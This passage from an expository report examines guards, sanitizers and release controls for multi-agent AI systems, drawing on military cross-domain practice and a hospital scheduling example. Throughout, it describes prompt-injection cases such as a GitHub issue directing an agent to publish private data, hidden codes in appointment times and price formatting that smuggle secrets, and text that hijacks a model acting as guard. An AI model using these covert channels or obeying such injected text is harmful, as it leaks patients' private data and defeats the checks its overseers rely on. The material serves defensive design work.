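The US Navy's guard, Radiant Mercury, is among the best documented. It checks, edits and downgrades messages in fixed formats, such as ship tracks, as they pass between American networks or to allies. *Tactical Command System* (2015), a Navy budget document, refers to more than 420 sites worldwide and lists users that include a missile-warning program and the Army's system for tracking friendly forces. The manufacturer, an independent team and government laboratories test each version in turn. Unformatted data goes through a separate review process. An earlier Navy budget document says that a "reliable human reviewer" helps the guard handle nonstandard messages.

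*Synchronization of Unique Identifiers Across Security Domains* (Mittrick and Moss, 2009) describes such a guard in use. The US military wanted identification numbers for its units that would be unique across all its networks. An unclassified server hands out blocks of numbers, and a server on the Secret network must request more from it. The request goes down through the guard, Radiant Mercury, and the new block comes back up. The unclassified server also sends up every change to its records so that the Secret side has a copy. Radiant Mercury compares each message with the expected format. If any part differs, it blocks the message and logs the action.

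The downward request only needs to contain the Secret server's account number. Nothing else on that server belongs in the message, so the guard doesn't have to recognize secrets.

The upward messages are riskier. Each contains a database command that the Secret server runs on its copy of the records. A format check can confirm that the command is well formed, but the command can still write false entries.

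Even this modest exchange took years to approve. The Army Research Laboratory installed the guard in May 2006 and had working software by November, but in February 2009 it still lacked permission to operate the link. Mittrick and Moss blame a reorganization of the approval process and poor communication between programmers and security reviewers, which led to several rewrites of the paperwork.

### How guards fail

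Guards work best on data in fixed formats. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that confidence in the checks falls as the data become more complex, and advises designers to limit the types of data they allow. A guard can check whether a latitude is in range. But a slide presentation may contain pictures, spreadsheets, fonts and links, with practically unlimited ways to hide a message among them, so a guard can only reduce how much hidden information gets through.

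Word lists are the weakest of the common checks. A list that contains an operation's code name won't catch a message about "that business off Norfolk next Tuesday". Word lists may well block harmless messages too, such as an invitation to a Secret Santa if the list includes "secret". The directorate states that word filters alone will not stop someone who is deliberately taking data out. They are better at catching mistakes, such as an officer attaching the wrong file.

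Human reviewers who know about the operation will understand the remark about Norfolk. However, people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and they get worse as messages become longer or more frequent.

A guard can also weaken after approval, even if no one attacks it. An administrator may misconfigure it or fail to install an update. More often, perhaps, someone needs it to pass a new kind of message at short notice. The directorate warns that a risk assessment for one use doesn't automatically cover another, and that adding a use may make the original use less safe. If the guard is too strict, staff may bypass it, as they did with the flash drives that carried agent.btz.

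A guard is software that reads hostile files, so attackers can target it directly. Everfox gives the example of a guard that inspects PDF documents, which needs a lot of complicated code to find every suspicious element. A flaw in how that code handles a malformed document might let an attacker take over the guard, which is connected to both sides. More thorough inspection can therefore create new vulnerabilities. This is a reason to keep the component that makes the final decision small, and to give it only data that other components have already rebuilt in a simple form.

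The Australian guidance and Everfox discuss these failures in general terms and name no incident in which a guard failed. Both support the advice to keep formats simple, but neither gives a failure rate to compare with the leak rates of AI agents.

### A checkpoint between agents

An operator can put a guard between agents by removing their direct connections and making an ordinary program deliver every message. The program identifies the sender by its login, since any agent can write "I am the billing agent". It then checks the format, copies the permitted fields into a new message, compares the labels with the recipient's permissions, and either delivers the message or holds it. Access to shared memory, files and tools has to go through the same program, or agents can use them to bypass it.

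If a guard's log contains the full text of every blocked message, it becomes a collection of the items that agents tried to send to the wrong place. It is safer to log the decision and the rule behind it, and keep the blocked text in the sender's own domain.

Converting documents to a different format, a standard method in classified guards, doesn't work as well for AI agents. The conversion makes an incoming document safe by destroying hidden code while preserving the meaning for the reader. But prompt injection does its harm through the meaning. An instruction to send the full patient record survives any conversion that leaves the sentence readable, so rebuilding a message protects the receiving agent only if the new format cannot contain sentences.

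The interceptor from El Yagoubi and colleagues already works as a partial guard against over-sharing, and multi-CaMeL works as a partial guard against hijacking. Neither had to determine on its own what a piece of free text revealed.

### How much a fixed field can carry

A field with k allowed values can carry at most log₂ k bits per message, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A field with five allowed values can carry at most about 2.3 bits, no matter what information the agent has or how it fills in the field. The maximum for a message with several fields is the sum of the maximums for each field.

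By this measure, the Army's link was very tightly restricted in one respect. Its identifiers are 64 bits long, so a guard that accepted any identifier in the downward request would let through up to 64 bits each time. If the guard accepted only the Secret server's own account number, the request's contents could carry no information. The Secret server also reports whether each update to its copy succeeded, which can carry one more bit.

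Now suppose that the hospital's scheduling agent writes to the outside clinic. It knows the patient's name, which the clinic's agent shouldn't get, and a careless coordinator may have given it the diagnosis as well. The hospital could restrict the message to four fields:

| Field | Allowed values | Maximum per message |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Request, confirm, change, cancel, ask for a phone call | 2.32 bits |
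| Appointment | One of 40 times that the clinic has offered | 5.32 bits |
| Earliest possible date | One of the next 30 days | 4.91 bits |
| Reference number | Filled in by the guard | 0 bits |

There are 5 × 40 × 30 = 6,000 possible messages, so each can carry at most 12.55 bits. A free-text note of 200 characters, using the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard, could carry about 1,314 bits, roughly 100 times as much. Normal English uses only a small part of that capacity, but a hijacked agent isn't limited to normal English.

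With these fields, the scheduling agent can't leak the diagnosis through carelessness, because there is nowhere to paste it. A deliberate leak is still possible, since a hidden instruction in the clinic's last message could define a code in which each appointment time stands for a different illness. The 6,000 combinations are enough to identify one illness from a long list, and revealing whether the patient has HIV takes only one bit. The calculation gives a limit on how much information can get out, but it doesn't measure how sensitive that information is.

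The hospital can tighten the limit further by having the guard allow only one message per appointment without a person's approval. A ten-digit phone number contains 33.2 bits, so an agent would need at least three of these messages to send one, which this rule would make much harder. Ordinary software could also choose the first time that suits both sides, so that the model couldn't encode information in its choice. The figures cover only the contents of a message, not its timing.

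Fixed fields work only if the designer has foreseen what the agents need to tell each other. The earliest-date field covers a patient who must stop taking her blood thinner before the appointment, without revealing to the clinic which drug she takes. But no field covers a patient who needs an interpreter, so the scheduling agent can only ask for a phone call, in which a member of staff can explain. After enough of these calls, someone will propose a notes field, which would solve the problem but raise the capacity from 12.55 bits to over a thousand. This is how operational pressure loosens a guard in practice. A list of ten common requirements would add only 3.3 bits.

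### Fixed rules or a model's judgment

Much of what agents tell each other doesn't fit into structured fields, so a guard has to judge free text. Designers disagree about whether to trust a language model with that.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue for fixed rules outside any model. A model cannot tell instructions from data, they say, because an attacker can imitate any mark of origin within the text. Forged text can therefore fool any filter that separates the two by content, including a second model acting as a guardian. They compare the problem to older attacks on databases, which engineers stopped by sending commands and data through separate channels.

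In their design, the model can only propose an action from a finite list, such as reading a document or sending an email. A fixed function then decides:

σ(action, parameters, context) → allow or deny

The context includes the user's identity and the labels on the data. If a hidden instruction leads the model to try to email a password file to an attacker, σ denies the request, however the instruction is worded, because the file's contents are confidential and nobody has declassified them.

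Bhattarai and Vu present both halves of the argument as theorems, but these prove less than one might expect. The first is that, for any learned filter, some input has a probability above zero of fooling it. That is compatible with a filter that fails once in ten million messages, and the proof is only a sketch. The second is that no forbidden action can happen if σ is correct and every action goes through it. This is nearly true by definition. The hard part is writing a correct σ, as Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge. They also don't claim that their design can perfectly sanitize free text.

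They set targets of no forbidden actions, fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked, and less than a 10% loss in task success, but report no results. Among existing systems with fixed rules, SEAgent loses little task success, but CaMeL's policies prevent it from completing most of the Slack tasks it could otherwise complete.

The case for using a model is that fixed rules can't detect what a sentence implies. "She'll need the usual arrangements after her last dialysis" contains no diagnosis code, but it tells the clinic that her kidneys are failing. Rules based on labels would block this message along with every harmless one from the same agent, while rules based on word lists would catch it only if someone had thought to include "dialysis". Classified practice supports the case for a model more than Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge, since Radiant Mercury's nonstandard messages go to a human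 reviewer. A model would take over that job without the fatigue a person develops after a hundred messages.

A cleared human reviewer would notice a paragraph that told them to approve everything, but a model acting as the guard may comply with it. If the guard and the sender run on similar models, text that hijacks one may also hijack the other.

The hospital can combine fixed rules with a model if the model can block messages but can't release them. The rules run first and decide which messages are permitted. The model then reads the permitted messages that contain free text and can hold any of them for a person to review. If an attacker fools the model completely, the hospital is no worse off than with the rules alone. The model can still cause delays by holding harmless messages. A model can also convert the scheduling agent's free text into the four fields before it is sent. Even if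 the model chooses the wrong values, the fields can't carry more than 12.55 bits. The dispute remains for permitted messages that have to stay in free text, because the hospital would depend on the model's judgment to check them.

### SAMOS: a gateway for tools

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents SAMOS, a rule-based guard between agents and their tools. It is built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. An agent connects only to the SAMOS gateway, which passes each request to the right tool. A developer or administrator gives every tool two high-or-low labels, one showing whether it reads from confidential sources and the other whether it writes to confidential places. The gateway also keeps a label for the whole session, based on the tools the agent has used.

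Ntousakis tested it on an attack against the official MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code in public or private repositories. A user asks an agent to handle the open issues in a public repository. In one issue, an attacker tells the agent to read all the owner's repositories and add what it learns about the owner to a public page. Without a guard, the agent opens a private repository and publishes personal information from it.

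SAMOS gives the session a low label when the agent reads the public issues. When the agent then tries to open the private repository, the gateway refuses, which stops the attack before any secret enters the context. Under a high-water mark, the agent could have opened the repository but could not have written to the public page afterwards.

The same rule would be awkward for the hospital, because the coordinator couldn't open the patient's record to check for a blood thinner once it had read the clinic's reply. Ntousakis suggests a second session with a different agent for such cases, though the two would then need a guard between them. He leaves teams of agents to future work.

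Labeling tools is much less work than labeling every item of data, but cruder. GitHub's tool for reading files opens both public and private ones, so no single label is right for it. Either the tool has to report the sensitivity of each file, or the developer has to split the tool in two and trust the agent to pick the right one. The only evidence is this one case. Ntousakis gives no rate for attacks blocked or legitimate work lost, and assumes that the tools are honest.

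### Agents from different organizations

Inside the hospital, one operator can route every message through one guard, assign the labels and read the logs, but it has no such power over the clinic. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, argue that most defences for agent teams assume a common authority, which agents with different owners lack. They give only hypothetical attack examples, without measurements.

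In one of them, a drug company's agent poses as a senior medical director and sends a hospital's agent invented guidelines that favor the company's products. If the two organizations have already exchanged cryptographic keys, a guard can prevent the impersonation by checking the signature on each message. The guard can't prevent the company's agent from giving bad advice under its own name.

A purchasing agent can signal to a partner at a different company by writing a price as 12.450 instead of 12.45. Each message passes a format check, and neither company sees enough to notice the pattern. A guard that rebuilds each message with every price written to two decimal places removes the signal. Rebuilding also removes signals hidden in extra spaces, unusual ways of writing a date and the order of items in a list.

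Guards that examine one message at a time also miss an outsider piecing together a secret from several individually harmless answers. This is harder to detect when the answers come from different organizations, since each has its own logs and the law or a contract may forbid sharing them. The hospital and the clinic could at least put the same reference number in both logs so that investigators could match the two records later.

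The hospital can also require the clinic to reply in fixed fields, which would leave no room for a hidden request for the patient's record. It can enforce this alone by having its guard reject any other reply. But the clinic would have to agree to the format, and a clinic that deals with 30 hospitals won't want to learn 30 forms.

The guard cannot control what the clinic does with a message afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate tells designers to look for onward connections, because a leak into one domain may spread to the next. The clinic's agent may send its appointments to a reminder service, which may use another company's model. So when the hospital decides what its guard should let through, it has to consider everyone the clinic's agent writes to, and it may not know who they are.

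## Sanitization and release: removing what the recipient may not have

A guard that finds a diagnosis in a message to the billing agent can block the message, but then nobody sends the bill. Sanitization removes or alters the sensitive parts of an item so that the rest can go to a less trusted recipient. Declassification lowers the label on the information itself, so everyone cleared for the lower level may read it. Both require someone to judge what the recipient may have.

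### How officials prepare a document for release

Obama's order on classified information includes rules meant to make later sanitization easier. Authors must mark each portion of a document, usually each paragraph, with its own level, so that an editor can see which paragraphs a reader with a Secret clearance may have. Where practicable, they must also put classified material in a separate addendum if there is only a small amount of it, or write a version that can circulate at the lowest possible level.

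Intelligence agencies do something similar with a tear line. The part of a report above the line may name an informant or describe an intercepted call. The part below repeats the substance without revealing how the agency learned it, and only that part goes to allies or the police. The author knows why each detail is sensitive and can word the lower part to protect the source. Someone who redacts a finished report has to work out what is sensitive, and may leave in a detail that identifies the source, such as the date of a conversation among only three people.

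For the same reason, the office that produced the information usually reviews its release. The order gives the power to declassify an item to the official who classified it, that official's successor or supervisor, and people with delegated authority. An agency that receives a request for a document containing another agency's secrets must refer the request to that agency. So the people who decide are well informed, but a report that draws on five agencies may need five reviews.

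A hospital could have the agent that manages clinical records write the releasable part. Because its records show that the patient takes a blood thinner, that agent can give the scheduling agent an earliest possible date without the reason. A coordinator that receives the whole record has to cut it down, as a redactor does.

### Text under the black box

A PDF file stores text as characters with positions on the page, and a black rectangle drawn over a sentence is a separate object. Unless the redactor also deletes the characters, a reader can copy them and paste them into another program.

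In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, who had chaired Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, filed a court document with several passages blacked out. Reporters copied the text from under the boxes and learned that prosecutors accused Manafort of lying about sharing polling data with a business associate. beSpacific's *A case study in PDF forensics* (2026) notes that the PDF Association, an industry body, wrote about the Manafort papers before turning to a more recent case.

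That case was the US Justice Department's release of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in December 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that people on social media had recovered blacked-out text, including an allegation about payments to witnesses, from a document in a civil case against two executors of Epstein's estate, again by copying and pasting. Since the document came from a lawsuit, the faulty redactions may have been made before the release, but the department published the file with the text still recoverable.

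Daring Fireball's *Trump Justice Department Dopes Made the Rookiest of Rookie Mistakes* (2025) contrasts this with the department's earlier release of the Mueller report. According to the blog, staff printed the report, redacted it in ink and scanned the pages into a new file. A scanner picks up only what is visible on the paper, so no hidden text survived. The width of a blacked-out gap can still help a reader guess the name underneath.

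Other failures occur when reviewers overlook a passage altogether. Even a perfect deletion tool would not remove a name that nobody had marked. The National Security Archive, which collects and publishes government records, reports that survivors who wanted to stay anonymous found their names in the Epstein files, even though the Justice Department had blacked out entire pages elsewhere with little justification. The German broadcaster DW found survivors' identifying details still in the department's online library, and audio specialists told it that redactions across the recordings were inconsistent.

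Agents can repeat both mistakes. The screen where a nurse approves a message might hide the diagnosis but leave it in the underlying data, which the receiving agent reads. An agent may also delete the diagnosis in one place and overlook it in another. To sanitize a message properly, software has to find every sensitive value and build a new message without those values.

### What, who, where and when

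The theory of declassification starts from the fact that useful systems release some information that depends on secrets. A password check, for example, has to reveal whether a guess was right. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the many definitions of a safe release by four questions, which the hospital might answer like this for its messages to the clinic:

- **What** may the system release? The earliest possible date, but not the reason for it.
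- **Who** controls the release? A rule that the hospital wrote or a nurse, but never the clinic.
- **Where** in the system may it happen? Only in the guard on the link to the clinic.
- **When** may it happen? Only after the patient has agreed to the procedure.

A rule that answers only one of these questions can still allow large leaks. If the hospital specifies only that releases must happen at the guard, the guard may send out the entire record. Later work therefore combined the questions. *Controlling the what and where of declassification in language-based security* (Mantel, 2007) combines two of them. Sabelfeld and Sands also propose principles that any sound definition should meet. One of them, non-occlusion, requires that a permitted release not mask other leaks. For instance, permission to send the date should not allow a message that hides the diagnosis in the choice of date.

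The question of who controls a release matters most when outsiders can write to the system. Sabelfeld and Sands ask whether an attacker could compromise the release mechanism and extract more than its designers intended. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers had answered this in 2001 with a property called robust declassification, under which an attacker who interferes with the system learns no more than one who only watches. Let S(s) be what an outsider observes when the secret is s, and S(s, a) what the same outsider observes after carrying out an attack a. The symbol ≈ means that the outsider can't tell two observations apart. The system is robust if, for any two secrets s₁ and s₂:

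if S(s₁) ≈ S(s₂), then S(s₁, a) ≈ S(s₂, a) for every attack a

Suppose a clinic that merely receives appointment times can't tell whether the patient has arthritis or cancer. In a robust system, the clinic still can't tell after sending the coordinator a cleverly worded message. Systems usually ensure this by preventing an attacker from influencing either the decision to release data or the data itself.

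Both conditions are necessary. If the coordinator sends whichever field the clinic requests "for verification", the clinic decides what is released. A fixed rule that releases only the date field prevents that. But if the clinic's message has hijacked the coordinator, the coordinator may encode the diagnosis in the date, and the rule will release it. Integrity labels can catch this because they show that the clinic's text influenced the date, but they would also flag a legitimate date that the coordinator chose after reading the clinic's free times. Robust declassification only rules out an attacker's influence, so it permits anything that the designers chose to release, however unwise.

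### How the shape of a team changes who receives a secret

A sanitizer for agents has to know who will receive a message, and in a larger team more agents can. El Yagoubi and colleagues' *AgentLeak* experiments compared a single agent with one fixed team of two. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 AgentLeak scenarios with six team structures each. In every scenario they tracked one field that the task did not permit the agents to disclose. The model Qwen3-32B wrote the agents' messages, and the LangGraph package connected them.

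The researchers looked for leaks in the same way as *AgentLeak*, but checked the model that judges paraphrases against 299 examples that two experts had labeled, 32 of them real leaks. The judge missed six of the 32 at *AgentLeak*'s cut-off score of 0.72 and two at 0.50, the cut-off the researchers used. The sample is small and the judge is a different model from *AgentLeak*'s, but the result suggests that *AgentLeak* may have undercounted paraphrased leaks.

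The table shows how often the tracked secret reached an agent that the larger structure had added, in runs without an attack.

| Structure | Secret reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 0% |
| Coordinator and six workers | 35.3% |
| Four agents that all write to each other | 45.6% |
| Seven agents that all write to each other | 44.1% |
| Ten agents that all write to each other | 44.7% |
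| Seven agents in a two-level hierarchy | 49.9% |

The highest rate was 52.2%, in the hierarchy with an attacker targeting the internal channels. The share of scenarios with any leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% across all structures and levels of attack. Attacks made much less difference than structure, so most of these disclosures happened during ordinary work.

The zero is true by definition, because a team of two has no added agents. The researchers also gave the added agents no permission to see the secret, so every disclosure to them counts as a violation. A hospital would presumably add an agent for a reason and give it some permissions. The three teams of seven offer a more informative comparison, because they differed only in how the agents were connected, and their rates ranged from 35.3% to 49.9%. The number of agents mattered little, since teams of four, seven and ten peers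 had almost the same rate.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also report that the secret reached some unauthorized recipient, old or new, in 84.3% to 86.0% of scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. By their definitions, this share should not exceed the share of scenarios with any unauthorized disclosure, which is about 62%. The comparison between structures doesn't depend on this measure, but the overall level of leakage is too uncertain to justify reporting it to a tenth of a percent.

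### Models and software matter as much as structure

The researchers repeated the experiment with three more models. Across the five larger structures, GPT-5-mini passed the secret to an added agent in 57.1% to 65.8% of scenarios, Llama 3.3 70B in 21.4% to 23.5%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 9.3% to 11.5%. The hierarchy was worst only for Qwen, so no structure was the most dangerous for every model. Newer models didn't consistently leak less, since GPT-5-mini leaked more often than the older Llama 3.3.

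Gemini's average was low, but it had a weakness that matters to a hospital. In the hierarchy, it forwarded structured items such as phone and account numbers in at most 3.7% of cases, but internal notes in 36.4% and criminal histories in 63.6%. It seems to have identified account numbers as private more reliably than sentences about someone's life.

Replacing LangGraph with another package, AutoGen, cut the rate in the hierarchy from 49.9% to 24.7%. In AutoGen, each agent along a chain has to repeat the secret in a new message for it to travel further. When the secret had to pass through at least one intermediary to reach any added agent, it got there in 2.8% of AutoGen runs and 60.3% of LangGraph runs. The difference probably arises because LangGraph keeps earlier information in a shared state that later agents can read. A hospital that organizes its agents in a chain of command may therefore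 get little protection from the chain if the software gives them a shared memory.

In a separate comparison of eight packages with the structure fixed, AutoGen had the highest leak rate at 43.4%, and Google's Agent Development Kit had the lowest at 0.3%. Three others were also below 0.7%. Agents got the name or number right in only 48.5% of the cases that the researchers could check against the record, so a low leak rate may partly reflect agents getting the secret wrong.

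Some kinds of conversation were much riskier than others. When one agent asked another to confirm a particular value, the exchange disclosed the secret 25.9% of the time, compared with less than 3% for handing over a task, explaining a decision or any other kind of turn. Such questions are common in offices. If the billing agent asks whether the patient is the one with arthritis, a plain "yes" discloses the diagnosis without containing any word that a filter could remove. (The researchers' tests for secrets pieced together from separate clues found no confirmed case.)

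### RECONS: detect, decide, transform

Ogundoyin and Ikram's sanitizer, RECONS, inspects an agent's output before it reaches another agent, a tool or shared memory. For example, the coordinator might ask the billing agent to charge account 4471-8820 for Tuesday's procedure and add that the patient is Maria Lopez, phone 555-0142, with rheumatoid arthritis.

**Detect.** The software looks for sensitive values in three ways. Fixed patterns and a program that recognizes names find the phone number, the account number and "Maria Lopez". A small model looks for less regular items. A larger model reads free text for sensitive meaning and should find the arthritis. The software assigns each value a type, which determines how it can be disguised later.

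For each value in a message, the software looks up whether the recipient may have it. The billing agent may have the account number but not the name, phone number or diagnosis. If the same message went to the scheduling agent, the software could leave the name in but would have to remove the account number.

**Transform.** The software leaves permitted values alone and changes the others according to their type:

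| Value | Type | Sent to the billing agent | Sent to the scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number | Fixed format | Unchanged | Encrypted as another number |
| Name | Sensitive in itself | Replaced with a pseudonym | Unchanged |
| Phone number | Fixed format | Encrypted as another number | Encrypted as another number |
| Diagnosis | Sensitive by its meaning | Reworded or removed | Reworded or removed |

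Format-preserving encryption turns a number into another number of the same form. Other software can process the result, and someone with the key can recover the original. An encrypted phone number may belong to a stranger, however, and an agent might send a text message to it. The same name always gets the same pseudonym, so the billing agent can tell that two bills concern one patient. To disguise a diagnosis, one model rewrites the sentence and another checks the result. After three failed attempts, the software deletes the passage. The checker is strict, and in one test it rejected "pending legal matter" as a substitute for "pending harassment lawsuit".

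### What RECONS kept and what it missed

The researchers tuned RECONS on 80 scenarios and tested it on the other 405. The test scenarios contained 34,581 cases in which a recipient should not receive a value and 303 in which it should. With no sanitizer, 96.7% of the forbidden values reached the recipient. The table compares four treatments. Presidio is an open-source tool that finds and removes standard kinds of personal data, and blanket redaction removes every value that the detector finds.

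| Treatment | Forbidden values that got through | Permitted values that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS with one list of permitted fields for all recipients | 29.8% | 100% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS let through slightly more forbidden values than blanket redaction but preserved over four times as many permitted ones. Blanket redaction would have deleted the account number from the bill. Ogundoyin and Ikram acknowledge that the comparison rests on few cases, because only 10 of the 405 scenarios contained a field that anyone was allowed to receive. They also report that 0% of permitted values got through without a sanitizer. This contradicts their definition of the measure, because nothing was there to remove those values.

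The third row weakens Ogundoyin and Ikram's main argument, that a sanitizer must consider who is about to receive each value. A simple list of permitted fields, the same for every recipient, preserved all the permitted values and let through only about half a percentage point more of the forbidden ones. In this test, most of the advantage over blanket redaction came from having any list of permitted fields. Knowing the recipient would probably matter more in the hospital, where the billing and scheduling agents need different fields, but this benchmark can't measure how much more, because so few of its agents may receive anything. *AgentLeak*'s interceptor, which used lists of permitted fields, lowered task success by 4.7 points, although Ogundoyin and Ikram also quote a drop of 30 to 65 points for blanket redaction in that benchmark. They did not measure task success for RECONS.

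Of the 10,116 forbidden values that still got through, the detector had missed 9,657, or 95.5%, in the first step. Most of the others were in places such as tool inputs and logs, where the software couldn't identify a recipient and fell back on a general list. Only seven were values that the software had found and tried to disguise, but this count may be too low because the same model judged both the rewrites and the final results.

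RECONS was worst at detecting the information that hospitals most need to protect. It let through 55.7% of values that depend on meaning, such as diagnoses, compared with 23.3% of values with a fixed format and 17.6% of names and similar values. The model that reads free text had found 39 of 40 sensitive values in a small trial, but that result was evidently a poor guide to how the full system would perform. Adding a pattern for local phone numbers raised their detection rate from 19.6% to 99.3%, but nobody can write patterns for every remark that might reveal a diagnosis such as arthritis. If the coordinator mentions that the patient's hands are too stiff to sign the form, the first step may find nothing, which leaves the other two steps nothing to act on.

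The researchers also tried withholding a value from a permitted recipient if that recipient could pass it to someone not permitted to have it. Because almost any agent in a well-connected team can reach almost any other, this rule blocked 14 of the 17 permitted disclosures in the sample, and the researchers dropped it.

### A model as release officer

RECONS tries to find sensitive values in the text. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FlowSeal, which instead starts from the protected records and uses a separate language model to check whether a draft message reveals anything in them.

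They first showed why the agent itself is a poor judge. An earlier defence gave the agent detailed instructions to verify a requester's identity and get the data owner's consent before sharing anything. This worked against people who asked openly. But when an outsider presented the request as ordinary collaborative work, the agent often didn't recognize it as a request for information and skipped these checks. In one set of tests, 52.2% of the sensitive items leaked. The outsider was in effect deciding when the release rules applied, which robust declassification is meant to prevent.

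In FlowSeal, ordinary software intercepts every call that writes or shares data, whatever the agent believes it is doing. It sends messages to trusted recipients and blocks messages to banned ones. If the recipient is unknown and there are protected records it may not see, the software gives those records and the draft to the checking model. The model sees nothing of the conversation and answers with a single word, SAFE or BLOCKED. In terms of labels, a message with content c may go to destination d only if:

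label(c) ⊑ label(d), or check(c, d) = SAFE

Here ⊑ means "is no higher than". Label rules alone would stop an agent that has read a protected record from writing to any outsider, so the checking model decides the exceptions. It could approve sending "Tuesday at ten" to the clinic, even though the coordinator has read the diagnosis, but block a remark about the patient's stiff hands. Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorized recipient unless the checking model wrongly answers SAFE, so the guarantee depends entirely on that model's judgment.

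In the researchers' tests, the checking model cut leakage in the collaborative-work attack from 52.2% to 0.5%, and leakage stayed between 0% and 3.3% across all the attacks. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% under the careful instructions. Most of the benefit came from the model's judgment. When the researchers replaced the model with a rule that always answered SAFE, 24.9% of sensitive items leaked, and when the rule always answered BLOCKED, the agent completed no tasks.

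FlowSeal was much worse at releasing information that it should have released. In tests where the data owner was willing to consent, the recipient got only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often under FlowSeal, 0.71 times per run compared with about once. That probably explains only part of the gap, because the agent asked at most about 30% less often but delivered at least 46% fewer items.

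Most of the remaining errors were of two kinds. The checking model missed some paraphrases, especially when the agent had worked a secret into a longer sentence. In another case, the agent disclosed a health detail that nobody had registered as a protected record, so the model had nothing to compare it with. FlowSeal doesn't protect anything missing from its list of records, which has the same role as RECONS's detector.

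### One release for one message

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a layer of software between agents and everything they can affect. The software labels data and carries the labels forward without trying to guess which parts of its context a model used. If an agent tries to send highly sensitive data to a recipient whose clearance is conditional, the software asks a person to approve that exact release as an exception.

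The approval applies only to the circumstances the software records with it: the agent and operation, the recipient, the versions of the source documents, their labels, the limits of the current task, a deadline, and a digest of the message. The digest is a short code computed from the message's contents, and it changes if even one character does. The software checks all of this again immediately before sending. The agent can use the approval only once and can't pass it to another agent. If the connection fails and nobody can tell whether the message arrived, the approval still counts as used, so the software never sends the message twice by accident.

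Suppose the clinic asks whether the patient takes anything that affects bleeding. The coordinator drafts "She takes a blood thinner and will stop it three days before", and a nurse approves it. If the clinic's next message leads the coordinator to add the diagnosis, the new version no longer matches the approved digest, so the software won't send it. The approval doesn't lower the sensitivity label on the patient's record. Permanently lowering a label requires a separate permission, which the model can't request with its ordinary tools.

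Zhang separates confidentiality from integrity here too. Approval to send data never makes the data trustworthy, so an action that requires trusted input stays blocked even if the nurse has approved the message. Software that uses a model to assess requests may refer them to a person or withhold an automatic approval, but it can't approve a release, whereas FlowSeal's checking model can release a message on its own.

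### What each system has to trust

| | RECONS | FlowSeal | Agent libOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may go out | Fields on a list of permissions | Text that a model finds unrelated to protected records, or records whose owner consents | One exact message |
| Who decides | Whoever wrote the list | The checking model or the data owner | A person, within limits the operator sets |
| Where | At messages, memory, tools and logs | At calls that write or share data | At calls that send labeled data to a recipient |
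| When | Whenever the list allows it | Whenever the model or owner agrees | Once, before a deadline |

RECONS depends on its permission lists and on its detector, which fails often. FlowSeal depends on a complete register of protected records and on a checking model that made errors much less often in the published tests, though those tests exclude prompt injection. The checking model doesn't see an outsider's messages, but it does see the agent's draft, which may repeat text the outsider wrote to mislead the model. Isolating the model from the conversation therefore reduces an attacker's influence without eliminating it. Consent also has to stay tied to the records it covers. In FlowSeal's published procedure, once a recipient counts as trusted, the software sends it messages without running the checking model. An implementation that didn't track which record the patient had agreed to share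 could release the patient's other records too.

Agent libOS doesn't need a model to recognize paraphrases, because a person reads the text. Its security still depends on trusting that person, the operator's register of recipients, the computer's operating system and anyone who can alter the database directly. In 33 scripted tasks, none of the agents' 119 actions was unauthorized, while a simple wrapper around the same tools allowed 20 unauthorized actions out of 29. All 12 longer runs with a real model also met the safety and task requirements. These results show that the software enforces its rules in the cases tested, but the tests didn't measure how well a busy nurse would judge a draft.

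Approving an exact message is also reliable only if the nurse can see everything in it. The digest covers the whole message, including any part that the approval screen doesn't display. If the coordinator attaches a PDF with a black rectangle over the diagnosis, the software will send the file the nurse approved, with the diagnosis still in it. A two-line message in plain text is much safer to approve, because she can read all of it.

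## Leaks that no single message shows

A nurse can read every word of a two-line message and still approve a leak, because the recipient may combine it with something equally harmless from last week. A message's timing can also carry a signal that doesn't appear in its text. Guards and sanitizers mostly check one message at a time, so they tend to miss both kinds of leak.

### How harmless facts add up

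Suppose the hospital refers a patient to an outside clinic that treats only cancer. The coordinator deletes the diagnosis and sends the scheduling agent the patient's name, the appointment time and the clinic's address. The scheduling agent needs all three, and RECONS would remove nothing, but anyone who looks up the address can work out the diagnosis.

The pieces may also reach different agents. The billing agent has a code for chemotherapy and the time of the session, but no name. The scheduling agent has the patient's name and the same time. Neither can tell who is having chemotherapy, but someone who sees both records can match them by time.

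In *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1990s series from America's National Computer Security Center, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues distinguish inference from aggregation. Inference means working out more sensitive information from less sensitive information. Aggregation arises when a collection needs a higher classification than any item in it. They grade inferences by how firmly the conclusion follows. If the clinic treats only cancer, the diagnosis follows by deduction. If it also sees people whose tests turn out clear, the conclusion needs an extra assumption. If nine in ten of its patients have cancer, the address only makes the diagnosis likely, and the hospital has to decide what level of likelihood is too high.

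The rules for combining labels don't help, because the join of two low labels is low. The scheduling agent is allowed to read the name and the address, so it is also allowed to read a message that contains both. The hospital could add a rule that gives this combination the same label as the diagnosis, but then the scheduling agent couldn't book the appointment.

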